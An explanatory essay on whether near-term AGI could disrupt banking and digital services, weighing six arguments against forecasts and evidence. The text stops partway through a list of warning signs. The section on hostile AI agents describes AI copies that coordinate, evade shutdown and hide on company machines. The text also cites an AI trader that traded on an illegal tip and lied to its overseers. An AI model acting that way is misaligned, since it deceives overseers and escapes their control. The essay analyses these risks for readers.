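# Would near-term AGI threaten banks and digital life? The arguments and the evidence

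## What the forecasts say and what banks and online services depend on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can. The leading AI companies say they aim to build it. By late 2026, some forecasters, AI developers and financial officials were warning that AGI, or the weaker systems that come before it, could disrupt banks, payments and the online services people use every day. Others think these warnings go further than the evidence supports. The dispute matters to ordinary households because most money now exists only as entries in bank computers, and people use it through phones, websites and cards.

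### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that AGI will arrive within a few years and bring down banking or much of online life. The weak claim is that AI makes serious fraud, computer break-ins and outages more frequent, but banks and online services keep working.

The strong claim reached a wide audience in the autumn of 2026. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies anticipate a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that shuts off access to financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company does not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable. A week later, *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) reported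 advice from Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the AI research company Elicit, to hold a few weeks' spending in cash, along with water, food and a generator, in case AI-powered attacks took out financial systems, power grids and the internet. By December, the fear had appeared in personal finance coverage. *Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a scenario in which criminals use AI to crack encryption and drain bank accounts, followed by a global financial meltdown.

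Some warnings that sound just as alarming are closer to the weak claim. Woollacott (2026), in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*, reported that Britain's AI minister advised people to open a second bank account. That advice is only useful if one bank keeps working while another is down. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a financial system out of action for a week, according to EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026). A week without payments would be very serious, but temporary. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) state the weak claim most carefully in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They argue that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) increase the speed, scale and complexity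 of cyberattacks. They think the same models also strengthen defence, though the costs may favour attackers.

The weak claim does not depend on AGI, since existing models may be enough to make attacks cheaper. The insiders who spoke to Curi also expected their major event sooner than many forecasters expect AGI. The weak claim could therefore hold even if AGI arrives late. Showing that AGI will arrive early would not be enough to establish the strong claim, because someone would still have to show how a very capable AI would stop payments.

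### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary with how it is defined. The economist Korinek (2025), in *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, defined it as AI that can perform "essentially all economically valuable cognitive tasks". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two other milestones. The first, "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

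As of late 2026, published forecasts range from 2027 to 2040 and beyond. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, all think the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In that conversation, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project traced their disagreement mainly to whether AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed stock of computing power.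 Erdil put the chance of such a runaway acceleration within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Arvind Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that a single date matters so much, arguing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

These dates shift considerably. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier since an April 2025 interview with Patel, which carried the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". Forecasters who expect faster progress have also overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own earlier scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run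 at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A bank would therefore be unwise to plan around any one year. Korinek suggested preparing for several cases at once: business as usual, AGI in about ten years, and AGI in one to five years.

### How a payment gets from one bank to another

Suppose Ana, who banks at Northbank, sends £50 to Ben, who banks at Southbank. Ana opens Northbank's app and passes an identity check, such as a fingerprint or passcode. The app then sets up an encrypted connection to the bank's computers. Encryption scrambles the traffic so eavesdroppers cannot read it, and a digital certificate stops an impostor's computer from passing as Northbank's.

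Northbank's software checks that Ana has the money, runs the payment through fraud filters, and lowers her entry in the bank's ledger by £50. The ledger is the bank's record of what it owes each customer, and Ana's money usually exists only as an entry in it. Northbank then sends an instruction through a payment network, which links the banks and carries messages between them in a common format. Southbank accepts the instruction and raises Ben's entry by £50. For an instant payment, all this takes seconds.

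The banks still have to settle with each other, which means making the final transfer of money that completes a payment. They usually do this through accounts they hold at the central bank. Some systems settle each payment individually, while others add up a batch and settle only the difference. For example, if Northbank's customers sent £100 million to Southbank's customers during the day and £92 million came back, Northbank pays Southbank £8 million. This netting reduces the cash banks need on hand, but a breakdown in the middle of a cycle leaves many payments half finished, with customers already spending money that the banks have not yet passed to one another.

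Banks rely at almost every step on software and services they did not make. Aldasoro and colleagues describe long, complex chains of proprietary and open source software, together with outside suppliers. Open source software is code that anyone may read and reuse. One free component for handling encryption or logging errors can end up inside the systems of thousands of firms, which then all share its flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms to underinvest in looking for these flaws, because a firm that finds one pays for the whole search while everyone who uses the code benefits.

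Cloud suppliers are a similar case. Many banks rent computing power and storage from outside companies, and their payment processors and fraud-screening firms may rent from the same supplier. A fault in a supplier's data centre can then take a bank offline even if the bank's own software is sound. Keeping a copy of the records with a second supplier helps, provided the bank can switch to it during an outage.

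Identity checks have a different weakness, because a bank recognizes Ana online only by a password, a device and perhaps a one-time code, so anyone who presents these can act as her. Some customers have begun giving their passwords to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, reported that some of these agents appeared to act without a prompt from the user, though the banks had seen no hack affecting customers' funds or accounts.

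Encryption is used along the whole route. It keeps Ana's passcode secret on its way to the bank, and related methods let one bank verify that an instruction really came from another. An attacker who could break these protections at will might read passwords and forge messages. That would be extremely dangerous but would not by itself empty the accounts, because a forged payment must still get past transfer limits, fraud filters and staff who compare records between banks.

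### Email, phones and cloud storage

Other online services depend on the same components. An email provider stores messages in large data centres, encrypts them in transit, checks users' passwords or codes, and uses a lot of open source software. Photo storage, messaging and phones depend on much the same things, and a phone accepts an update only if the maker's digital signature is valid. Mills reported that in October 2026 researchers had found major flaws in a programming language that runs millions of websites. Flaws like these affect any organisation that uses the language, not just banks. Lee and Thompson (2026) wrote in *The five most important debates in AI right now* that, by the end of November, several weeks of software outages had sharpened worries about an AI "cyber-pocalypse".

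The services also depend on one another. Ana's bank may send a login code to her phone, the phone company may let her reset her account by email, and the email provider may send a reset code to her phone. A thief who takes over one of these accounts can often use it to get into the others. And if the local internet connection fails, Ana can't reach Northbank's app even though nothing is wrong at Northbank. Still, systems that share parts are not all equally easy to reach. A bank's public website and its ledger commonly run on separate machines with barriers between them, so a flaw that takes down the website may leave the balances untouched.

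### Software flaws and bank runs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, a login page might accept a very long user name and, by mistake, run the last part of it as a command. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw, in this case a user name ending in a harmful command. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no fix for it exists. Once the maker learns of it, programmers can write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.

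A patch protects only those who install it. Banks usually test changes first because a careless update can itself stop payments, and Aldasoro and colleagues note that complex software and intricate supply chains make patching harder. Until a bank installs the patch, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw is. Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

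Each flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities has an entry, called a CVE, and a severity score of up to 10. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that the highest scores go to flaws that an outsider with no privileges can use with little effort to do grave harm, such as taking control of a whole machine. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. The score rates the flaw itself and is a poor guide to the risk at any particular bank, which may not use the software or may have shut off the route to it.

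A bank can also fail while its software is working normally. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because they fear the bank will fail. Banks lend out most of the money they take in. If a bank owes depositors £100 million and holds £15 million in cash and assets it can sell quickly, withdrawals of £20 million force it to borrow in a hurry or sell loans at a loss. Those losses can make the depositors' fear justified even if it was groundless at first. Deposit insurance reassures the savers it covers, but large business deposits often exceed the limit. A cyber run is a bank run set off by a cyberattack, and it could start with a rumour about missing balances. Mills also mentions an economist's suggestion from September 2026 that AI agents might cause a run without any fear by all moving their users' cash into higher-yielding accounts at the same time.

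### Five levels of harm

"Attack" can mean anything from a scam call to a national emergency, so it helps to sort attacks by how much harm they do. The examples here are invented.

1. Fraud on single customers. A caller with an AI-made copy of a daughter's voice persuades a retired teacher to send £4,000.
2. Theft of data. An intruder copies the names, addresses and account numbers of 50,000 customers. Nobody's balance changes.
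3. Theft of money from an institution. An intruder inside a bank's payment system issues forged instructions, and £20 million of the bank's money leaves for accounts abroad.
4. A long outage. Attackers lock up a bank's main and backup computers, and for nine days its customers can neither pay nor withdraw.
5. Simultaneous failure or corrupted records at many institutions. A poisoned update to software that forty banks share alters balances for two weeks before anyone notices, and the banks cannot agree on which backups are clean.

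Harm at the fifth level is systemic: it spreads from one institution to many and hurts the wider economy.

Each level of attack requires something extra of the attacker, so evidence for one level is not evidence for the next. The scam caller only has to fool one person and never touches the bank's computers. Copying data requires a way into those computers. Stealing the bank's money requires the ability to create payments that pass its checks and to move the money out before anyone recalls it. Causing a nine-day outage requires defeating the backups and then keeping ahead of the staff trying to restore service. To hit forty banks at once, an attacker must find a part they all share or count on panic to spread the damage. Motives also differ between levels. Criminal groups mostly want money, and thieves generally want the bank to keep running, while states are more likely to seek disruption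 for its own sake. A boom in fraud could therefore leave the risk at the fifth level unchanged.

News coverage often mixes these levels. During the alarm over encryption in early December 2026, Money Talks News' *Can AI Crack Your Bank's Encryption?* (2026) told readers that the encryption protecting their money was unbroken and that AI scammers on the phone were the bigger worry, which compares a fear about the highest levels with a danger at the first. Curi cites a hacker's theft of data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers as a sign of the damage one person can do, and it is one, but at the second level. The weak claim requires only a rise in harm at any of the first four levels. For banking, the strong claim requires harm at the fifth, and a lower-level case supports it only if the same weakness, such as a flaw in software that many banks share, would also let an attacker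 cause harm at a higher level.

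## The arguments from near-term AGI to financial and digital breakdown

People who expect AI to cause harm at the higher levels worry about different causes, including hackers, market panics and borrowers who have lost their jobs. Most of what they say falls under six arguments, most of which do not require AGI. Few proponents lay out these arguments premise by premise, but doing so makes it easier to see which step is doubtful.

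### Cheap discovery of flaws in shared software

Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements make most of this argument, though they do not predict its conclusion:

1. Frontier models find flaws in software, and write exploits for them, much more cheaply than human experts can.
2. Many banks and online services run the same software, so a single flaw exposes all of them.
3. Attackers use some of these flaws before defenders have patched them.
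4. Some of the flaws open a way into systems that banks cannot do without, such as ledgers and payment systems.

Therefore, one attacker can stop or corrupt many institutions at the same time.

Hacking suits AI models because an attack proceeds in steps, and after each step the target computer returns output, such as an error message, that shows whether it worked. The model can immediately use that output to adjust the next step. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released it only to selected partners. A full attack using that model would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Other frontier models would cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest models $50 to $100. A gang with $100,000 could pay for 10 to 20 attempts with Mythos, or at least 1,000 with one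 of the cheapest models. These prices are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and a cheap model is more likely to fail.

Premise 4 has the least support. A flaw in common web software might let an intruder into the websites of forty banks, but each bank arranges its internal systems differently, so the intruder needs a separate path from each bank's website to its ledger. Without premise 4, the argument still supports thefts of data and outages at individual banks, but not harm at the fifth level. Existing models are enough for the first three premises. AGI would matter mainly for the fourth, because it could work out all forty paths at once.

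### The attacker's advantage and the reply to it

Premise 3 depends on the old argument that an attacker needs only one way in. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada apply it to finance under the name "defender's dilemma" in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024).

A hypothetical example shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose outsiders can reach 200 of a bank's systems, and each has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw in any month. If the flaws occur independently, the chance that at least one system has one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Halving the risk at every system only lowers this to about 63%. To get below 10%, the bank would have to cut the risk at each system by a factor of about 19.

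The reply is that a software maker sees its own code first, so it can run a frontier model over a new program and fix the flaws it finds before release. Attackers then have to search code that the same tools have already checked. Fixes also last, because once customers install a patch, attackers can't use that flaw against them again and have to find another. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, defenders could eventually remove nearly all of them.

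After getting in, an intruder must also avoid detection at every later step. If reaching the ledger takes ten more steps, and the bank's monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each one, the intruder completes all ten unnoticed only about 11% of the time.

The reply is weaker for open source code, which attackers can read as soon as defenders can, and for old systems that banks are afraid to change. Programmers also add new flaws when they write new code, and better models may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Aldasoro and colleagues saw a jump in security fixes to the Firefox browser after Anthropic announced Mythos, but they leave open whether the pace will fall again as flaws run out. They expect the balance between attackers and defenders to depend on who has access to the best models and who can pay to run them. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to expect more break-ins while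 attackers have new tools and much old software remains unpatched, but a much weaker reason to think that attackers will stay ahead permanently.

### Impersonation that defeats identity checks

An attacker who can pass as a customer does not need a flaw in the bank's software:

1. AI can imitate a person's voice, face or writing convincingly and at very little cost.
2. Banks accept the imitation as proof of identity, or it persuades customers to approve the payment themselves.
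3. Criminals can try this on very large numbers of customers at once.

Therefore, criminals can take money from accounts faster than banks can stop them.

According to Axios' *AI's threat to your money*, Laura Spiekerman, a co-founder of the fraud-prevention firm Alloy, believes people should keep their money differently, because AI has made scams "so convincing and so cheap". Several experts on the same conference panel thought fraudsters were already ahead of the banks, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a similar warning about fraud. Alloy benefits from such concern. Still, the argument relies only on what AI can already do.

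Banks have the most control over premise 2, because they decide what counts as proof. Juan Pablo Ortega, a co-founder of the payments company Yuno, told the panel that banks should make passkeys compulsory. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the customer's device, so a thief with a perfect copy of Ana's voice still cannot log in as Ana. Passkeys do not help if a caller persuades Ana to make the payment herself. A second check on large payments, which Axios also lists as a remedy, might help in that case. Spiekerman suggested that customers keep savings apart from everyday money, with different checks on each, as some cryptocurrency owners do.

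Most of the harm on this route stays at the first level. A thief could cause harm at the third level by impersonating an employee with authority over the bank's own payments. The harm would go further only if fraud became so common that customers of many banks withdrew their money at the same time, which neither Spiekerman nor Ortega predicts.

### Mathematical advances that break encryption

Much of the encryption in banking depends on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 on paper and get 3,233, but it takes longer to start from 3,233 and find the two factors. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the same problem with numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to factor numbers of that size in a useful time. The scenario that The Straits Times described, in which criminals use AI to crack encryption and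 drain bank accounts, needs these steps:

1. Encryption is secure only while certain mathematical problems take too long to solve.
2. AI finds a fast solution to one that banks and online services rely on.
3. Attackers get a working version before the banks have switched to encryption that resists it.
4. Forged messages then get past the banks' other checks.

Therefore, attackers can read passwords, forge payments and send out fake software updates across much of the digital economy.

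AI models' 2026 findings about encryption have made premise 2 more believable. Premise 3 is more doubtful. A company whose AI discovers a way to break encryption has strong reasons to keep the details secret and warn the banks, and a thief would have to turn a mathematical result into a program that works on real keys. Different kinds of encryption also rely on different mathematical problems, so banks may have another kind they can switch to. But switching can take years, because it means replacing the encryption in cards, cash machines and old software. Attackers can also record encrypted traffic today and read it after a breakthrough, so they could still steal some data even if the banks switch before anyone can forge a payment.

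If all four premises hold, this route reaches the fifth level. A system that was exceptionally good at mathematics and poor at everything else would be enough, so the route does not require AGI.

### AI agents acting without permission

In the arguments about software flaws, impersonation and encryption, a person directs the attack. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered what would happen if the AI systems themselves were hostile. The essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, is about humanity in general. For banks and online services, the argument would go as follows:

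1. Whoever builds the first AI that can do roughly the intellectual work of a person can run several hundred million copies of it.
2. The copies have aims that conflict with people's, and they coordinate with one another.
3. They acquire money and computers that people cannot switch off.
4. Disabling or taking over banks and online services serves their aims.

Therefore, they can do so at many institutions at once.

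The number in premise 1 is large because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036 and used another researcher's estimates of the computing power needed for training and running it. By these estimates, the computing power used to train the model could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If one copy in a thousand worked on breaking into banks, that would be a few hundred thousand skilled hackers.

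One objection is that people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky replied that the AIs could get people to rent property for them through persuasion, payment or threats, or could hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. Another objection is that banks and governments could defend themselves with their own AI. Karnofsky thought this would not help if AIs everywhere worked together toward shared aims that differ from people's. That reply requires the banks' own AI to turn against them, so the argument depends heavily on premise 2. Karnofsky said in the essay that he was assuming this premise, and left the reasons for believing it to later work.

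Premise 4 is also uncertain. Karnofsky listed trading on financial markets and renting servers among the ways AIs could gain resources, and both require working payment systems. Hostile AIs might therefore leave the banks alone for a long time. The argument's conclusion extends to the fifth level and beyond, but it depends on there being a very large number of AGIs.

A milder version of the argument needs only today's AI. An agent with no hostile aims may still break rules to reach the goal its owner set. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told an AI trader that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied to its overseers about it. If an agent like that controlled a firm's money, it could cause the firm a large loss, which is harm at about the third level. Such agents would threaten many firms together only if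 they went wrong at the same time.

### Trading and deposit systems that react alike

AI systems could also cause a panic while doing just what their owners want. Danielsson and Uthemann argue roughly as follows:

1. Banks and funds leave trading and cash management to AI systems that learn from much the same data.
2. In a crisis, each institution does better if it sells or withdraws before the others.
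3. The AI systems recognise this at nearly the same moment and act on it at once.
4. The authorities respond too slowly to stop them.

Therefore, a shock that the financial system might have absorbed over several weeks becomes a crisis within hours or minutes.

Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their model relies on strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two funds each hold £100 million of the same bonds. If both hold, each keeps the full £100 million. If only one sells, it gets £95 million, and the fall in price leaves the other with £70 million. If both sell together, each gets £80 million.

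A fund should hold if it is sure the other will hold, because £100 million is better than £95 million, and sell if it is sure the other will sell, because £80 million is better than £70 million. If p is the chance that the other fund sells, holding is worth 100 − 30p on average and selling is worth 95 − 15p, so selling is better when p is above one third. A fund can therefore have good reason to sell even when it thinks the other will probably hold. Human managers reach that point at different times, and some hesitate, but two AI systems with the same data may reach it in the same second.

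According to Danielsson and Uthemann, AI in this way worsens existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of cash under stress. It can also calm markets. When the systems calculate that others will hold their assets, they hold too or buy at the lower price, and a small shock fades. Markets could then look safer in ordinary times but be more prone to sudden collapse.

Other writers support parts of the argument. Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey warned in 2020 of a "model monoculture" in which many firms use similar AI and share its weaknesses, according to *The Innovation Tax* (2026). Korinek pointed to the crash of 1987, when programs that sold shares automatically as prices fell helped push prices down further. AI agents are faster and harder to understand than those programs, and Korinek predicted that the next crash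 could come from the agents' economy. Korinek also saw the beginnings of a separate payment system in the prepaid credits that software uses to pay for AI models. That market was worth about $10 billion a quarter in mid-2025, six times the figure a year earlier. But dollars fully backed the credits, so holders had little reason to rush to redeem them.

Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Danielsson (2025) pointed out in *AI and financial stability* that stopping the AI would be harder, because firms that depend on it might be unable to function without it.

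The first premise is the most open to question. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), by the economists Danielsson and Uthemann, predicts that AI will take over more and more senior decisions because it is cheaper and performs better, even if the authorities would prefer caution. But a firm can let AI recommend a sale and still require a person to approve a large one, and firms with different customers and debts will not all want to sell at the same moment. Central banks could also prepare loans that start automatically, which would weaken premise 4. The route can reach the fifth level, since many institutions could run out of cash together, although their software and records would be intact. It does not need AGI, since the programs of 1987 were far simpler than today's models.

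### Job losses that turn into loan losses

The slowest route to a banking crisis starts in the labour market:

1. AI replaces office workers faster than they can find other jobs at similar pay.
2. Total spending falls, because lower prices, new investment and government support do not make up for the lost wages.
3. Households and firms stop repaying loans that they took out when their incomes were higher.
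4. The losses are large enough to bring down many lenders at about the same time.

Therefore, AI causes a financial crisis without attacking anything.

Korinek gave European financial supervisors a version of this argument in June 2025, using a planning scenario in which AGI arrives within one to five years. Korinek called automated cyberattacks very important but set them aside to focus on the economy. In this scenario, AI displaces people in intellectual jobs first, revenue shifts suddenly between companies, and governments collect less tax. Interest rates surge just as many incomes fall, which makes debts harder to repay, and households, firms and governments default more often. Political unrest adds to the danger.

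Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of economists named large-scale job displacement as a possible risk of AI, though they acknowledged knowing little about the size and timing of the effects. Premise 1 is therefore a mainstream concern. The claim that job losses would bring down the financial system is much more contested, and the dispute over it became public in February 2026.

### Citrini Research's 2028 scenario

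On February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. It is labelled "a scenario, not a prediction". In this scenario, by the date of the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

The trouble starts in software. AI coding tools let companies build programs they used to rent, so software firms lose sales, cut staff and spend the savings on more AI. Their customers cut staff too, and a company that dismisses 15% of its employees cancels 15% of its software licences, which reduces software sales further. Meanwhile, AI agents shop around for consumers, which lowers profits at businesses that rely on people's habits and impatience. The agents also avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by using stablecoins, digital tokens designed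 to keep a fixed value against a currency.

Office workers who lose their jobs spend less. One character in the memo goes from earning $180,000 as a product manager to $45,000 as an Uber driver. The best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of all consumer spending, so Citrini Research estimated that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3–4%. Companies with weaker sales turn to AI to save money, and the cycle repeats with "no natural brake".

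The losses reach finance through private credit, loans from investment funds rather than banks. Many of these funds had lent to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing. In the scenario, the customer-service company Zendesk fails to meet the terms of $5 billion in loans. Some of the funds' managers also own life insurers, which have put households' savings into the same loans. This exposes households, even though the funds look safe because they have no depositors who can run. Regulators make the insurers hold more capital against these loans, the insurers struggle to raise it, and markets crash in November 2027.

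Mortgages are the last part of the scenario. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers with excellent credit would keep earning roughly what they earned when they took out the loan. In the scenario, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year by June 2028, and late payments are rising in areas with many technology and finance workers. But late payments remain well below their 2008 level, and the memo describes no failure of the payment system.

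The essay spread quickly. Share prices fell the next day, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip may have been the first that a self-published work of fiction helped cause. The economist Noah Smith thought traders had simply all got scared at once, since many of the falling shares belonged to companies the essay named. According to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), investors had begun to treat such questions as near-term risks. The fall is evidence of what worried investors that week, but it is weak evidence about whether the scenario is likely.

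### The economists' replies

Much of the criticism concerned premise 2, the fall in total spending. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complained that the Citrini essay has no explicit economic model, so readers cannot check why the economy crashes. Smith found two "vaguely plausible" ways an AI boom could cause a crash, including a financial crisis that starts with failing companies, but thought neither was very likely.

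Several critics objected to "Ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that appears in national statistics but never circulates among consumers. The economist Brian Albrecht pointed out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. If wages shrink and profits grow, the owners of AI spend the profits or save them, and savings fund investment such as data centres. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) argued that output cannot keep rising while total spending collapses. This is a sound objection to the phrase "Ghost GDP", but it applies less to the rest of the scenario, in which output itself begins to fall in 2027.

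In *On that AI "doom loop"*, Neil Shearing (2026) of the consultancy Capital Economics wrote that cheaper services normally leave other households and firms with more to spend, but that demand and incomes could fall across the economy if a few technology companies collect most of the gains and save them. He expected governments to respond by taxing the profits and spending the money, and noted how readily they had acted during the pandemic.

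Flight also doubted the speed in premise 1. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In early 2026, survey data showed no surge in daily use of AI at work, and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. Citadel Securities added that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power, and that if computing cost more than labour for some task, firms would keep the worker. The survey and job figures predate many of 2026's advances in AI, so they are weak evidence about 2028, but the argument about computing costs depends less on the date.

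*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) partly supports Citrini with a formal model showing that competing firms can automate more than is good for them, even when all of them see the danger. Suppose, using numbers close to the paper's own, that a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30. The firm saves $70 by automating. The dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost pay elsewhere and used to spend half of their pay on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the one that automated bears only $3.50 of that loss. With these numbers, each firm in the model automates almost twice as much as would be best for all of them together. In the model, wage cuts do not solve the problem once it starts, but a tax on automation does.

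In the basic version of this model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, which is close to the assumption that Albrecht and Flight reject. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax their assumption and find that the problem remains. Their result makes Citrini's spiral of layoffs more believable. But the model covers only firms and their customers, so it doesn't show that too much automation would lead to a wave of lender failures.

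There is some historical precedent for slow harm to wages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, described the "Engels' pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, believes that Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. But lenders can adjust to changes this slow, whereas in Citrini's scenario the whole collapse takes about two years and spreads to mortgages that were sound when lenders made them.

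Debt is therefore the central question. Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, could not think of a technology that had caused a financial crisis by disrupting industries, and noted that the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended. The one exception he allowed was that heavily indebted people and firms that lose from AI may cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but Citrini's story involves such borrowers, namely software companies and homeowners.

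Albrecht's argument about jobs leaves the same gap. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. In the time the AI takes to do an hour's worth of human care, it could do ten hours' worth of human coding. A person could do only one, so it makes sense for people to do the caring. Albrecht concluded that people will always have a comparative advantage in some work, though perhaps at lower wages. But mortgage payments don't fall when wages do. If Citrini's product manager pays $3,500 a month on a home loan, that takes 23% of a $180,000 salary and 93% of a driver's $45,000.

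Premise 2 remains the weakest part of the argument because it requires lower prices, new investment and government help to all fall short at once. Korinek expects interest rates to surge as output expands rapidly, while in Citrini's scenario the rate on ten-year US government debt falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, which would help some borrowers refinance.

This route requires something close to AGI, because AI would have to be much better than it is today to leave displaced workers with few well-paid jobs to move to. It reaches the fifth level only if the losses spread from private lenders and insurers to many banks. That would take time, since in Citrini's scenario well-paid workers live on their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. Citrini Research considers the delay dangerous because it keeps the problem out of official statistics, but it would also give governments and lenders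 months to act, unlike a cyberattack.

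## The signs that should appear first

In most of the six arguments, smaller harms lead up to a banking collapse. A gang that can break into forty banks can also break into three, and a system-wide panic would probably begin with depositors leaving one bank. If the forecasts are right, some of these smaller events should appear first, and anyone can decide in advance where to look for them and how much change would count as evidence.

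A testable version of the strong claim is that by the end of 2031 AGI will have arrived and AI will have caused either a systemic episode of cyberattacks or a comparable wave of failures among lenders. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) describes a systemic episode as one in which cyberattacks are simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a supplier that many banks use.

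### What makes a sign informative

A sign supports a forecast only if it is more likely to appear if the forecast is true than if it is false. Scam calls, for example, would probably increase whether or not banks were heading for collapse, so an increase would be weak evidence of collapse. Bayes' theorem calculates how likely the forecast is after the sign appears, using the probability someone gave the forecast beforehand, called the prior, and the probability of seeing the sign if the forecast is true and if it is false.

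All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Imagine 100 possible futures, with the strong claim true in 20 of them, so the prior is 20%. Now take a demanding sign, such as intruders altering balances at several banks. Suppose the chance that it is still missing at some agreed date is 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. It is then missing in 6 of the 20 futures and in 72 of the other 80. The claim is true in 6 of those 78 futures, or about 8%:

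(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

An easier sign, such as attackers exploiting new flaws faster, might have a 0.9 chance of appearing if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. It would then appear in 18 of the 20 futures where the claim is true and 48 of the 80 where it is false, so seeing it would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to only about 27% (18 of 66). The demanding sign appears in 14 of the 20 and only 8 of the 80, so seeing it would raise the probability to about 64% (14 of 22).

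Several easy signs together can seem like stronger evidence than they are. Three signs like the one above would raise the probability from 20% to about 46% if they were independent. But faster exploitation, more data thefts and more expensive insurance may all have the same cause, in which case the later signs add little evidence to the first.

### Nine signs, from early to late

The thresholds below are judgements and, where possible, are well outside the range of earlier years. It helps to set them before looking at new data, because almost any year's figures include something alarming.

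1. More critical flaws come to light. The measure is the number of new CVEs per day with a severity score of 9 or more, and the source is the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven a day in 2018–21 and ten a day in 2022–25, so an average above 20 over a full year would count. This is the weakest sign on the list. The total also grows when there is more software and more people checking it, and defenders find many of the flaws.

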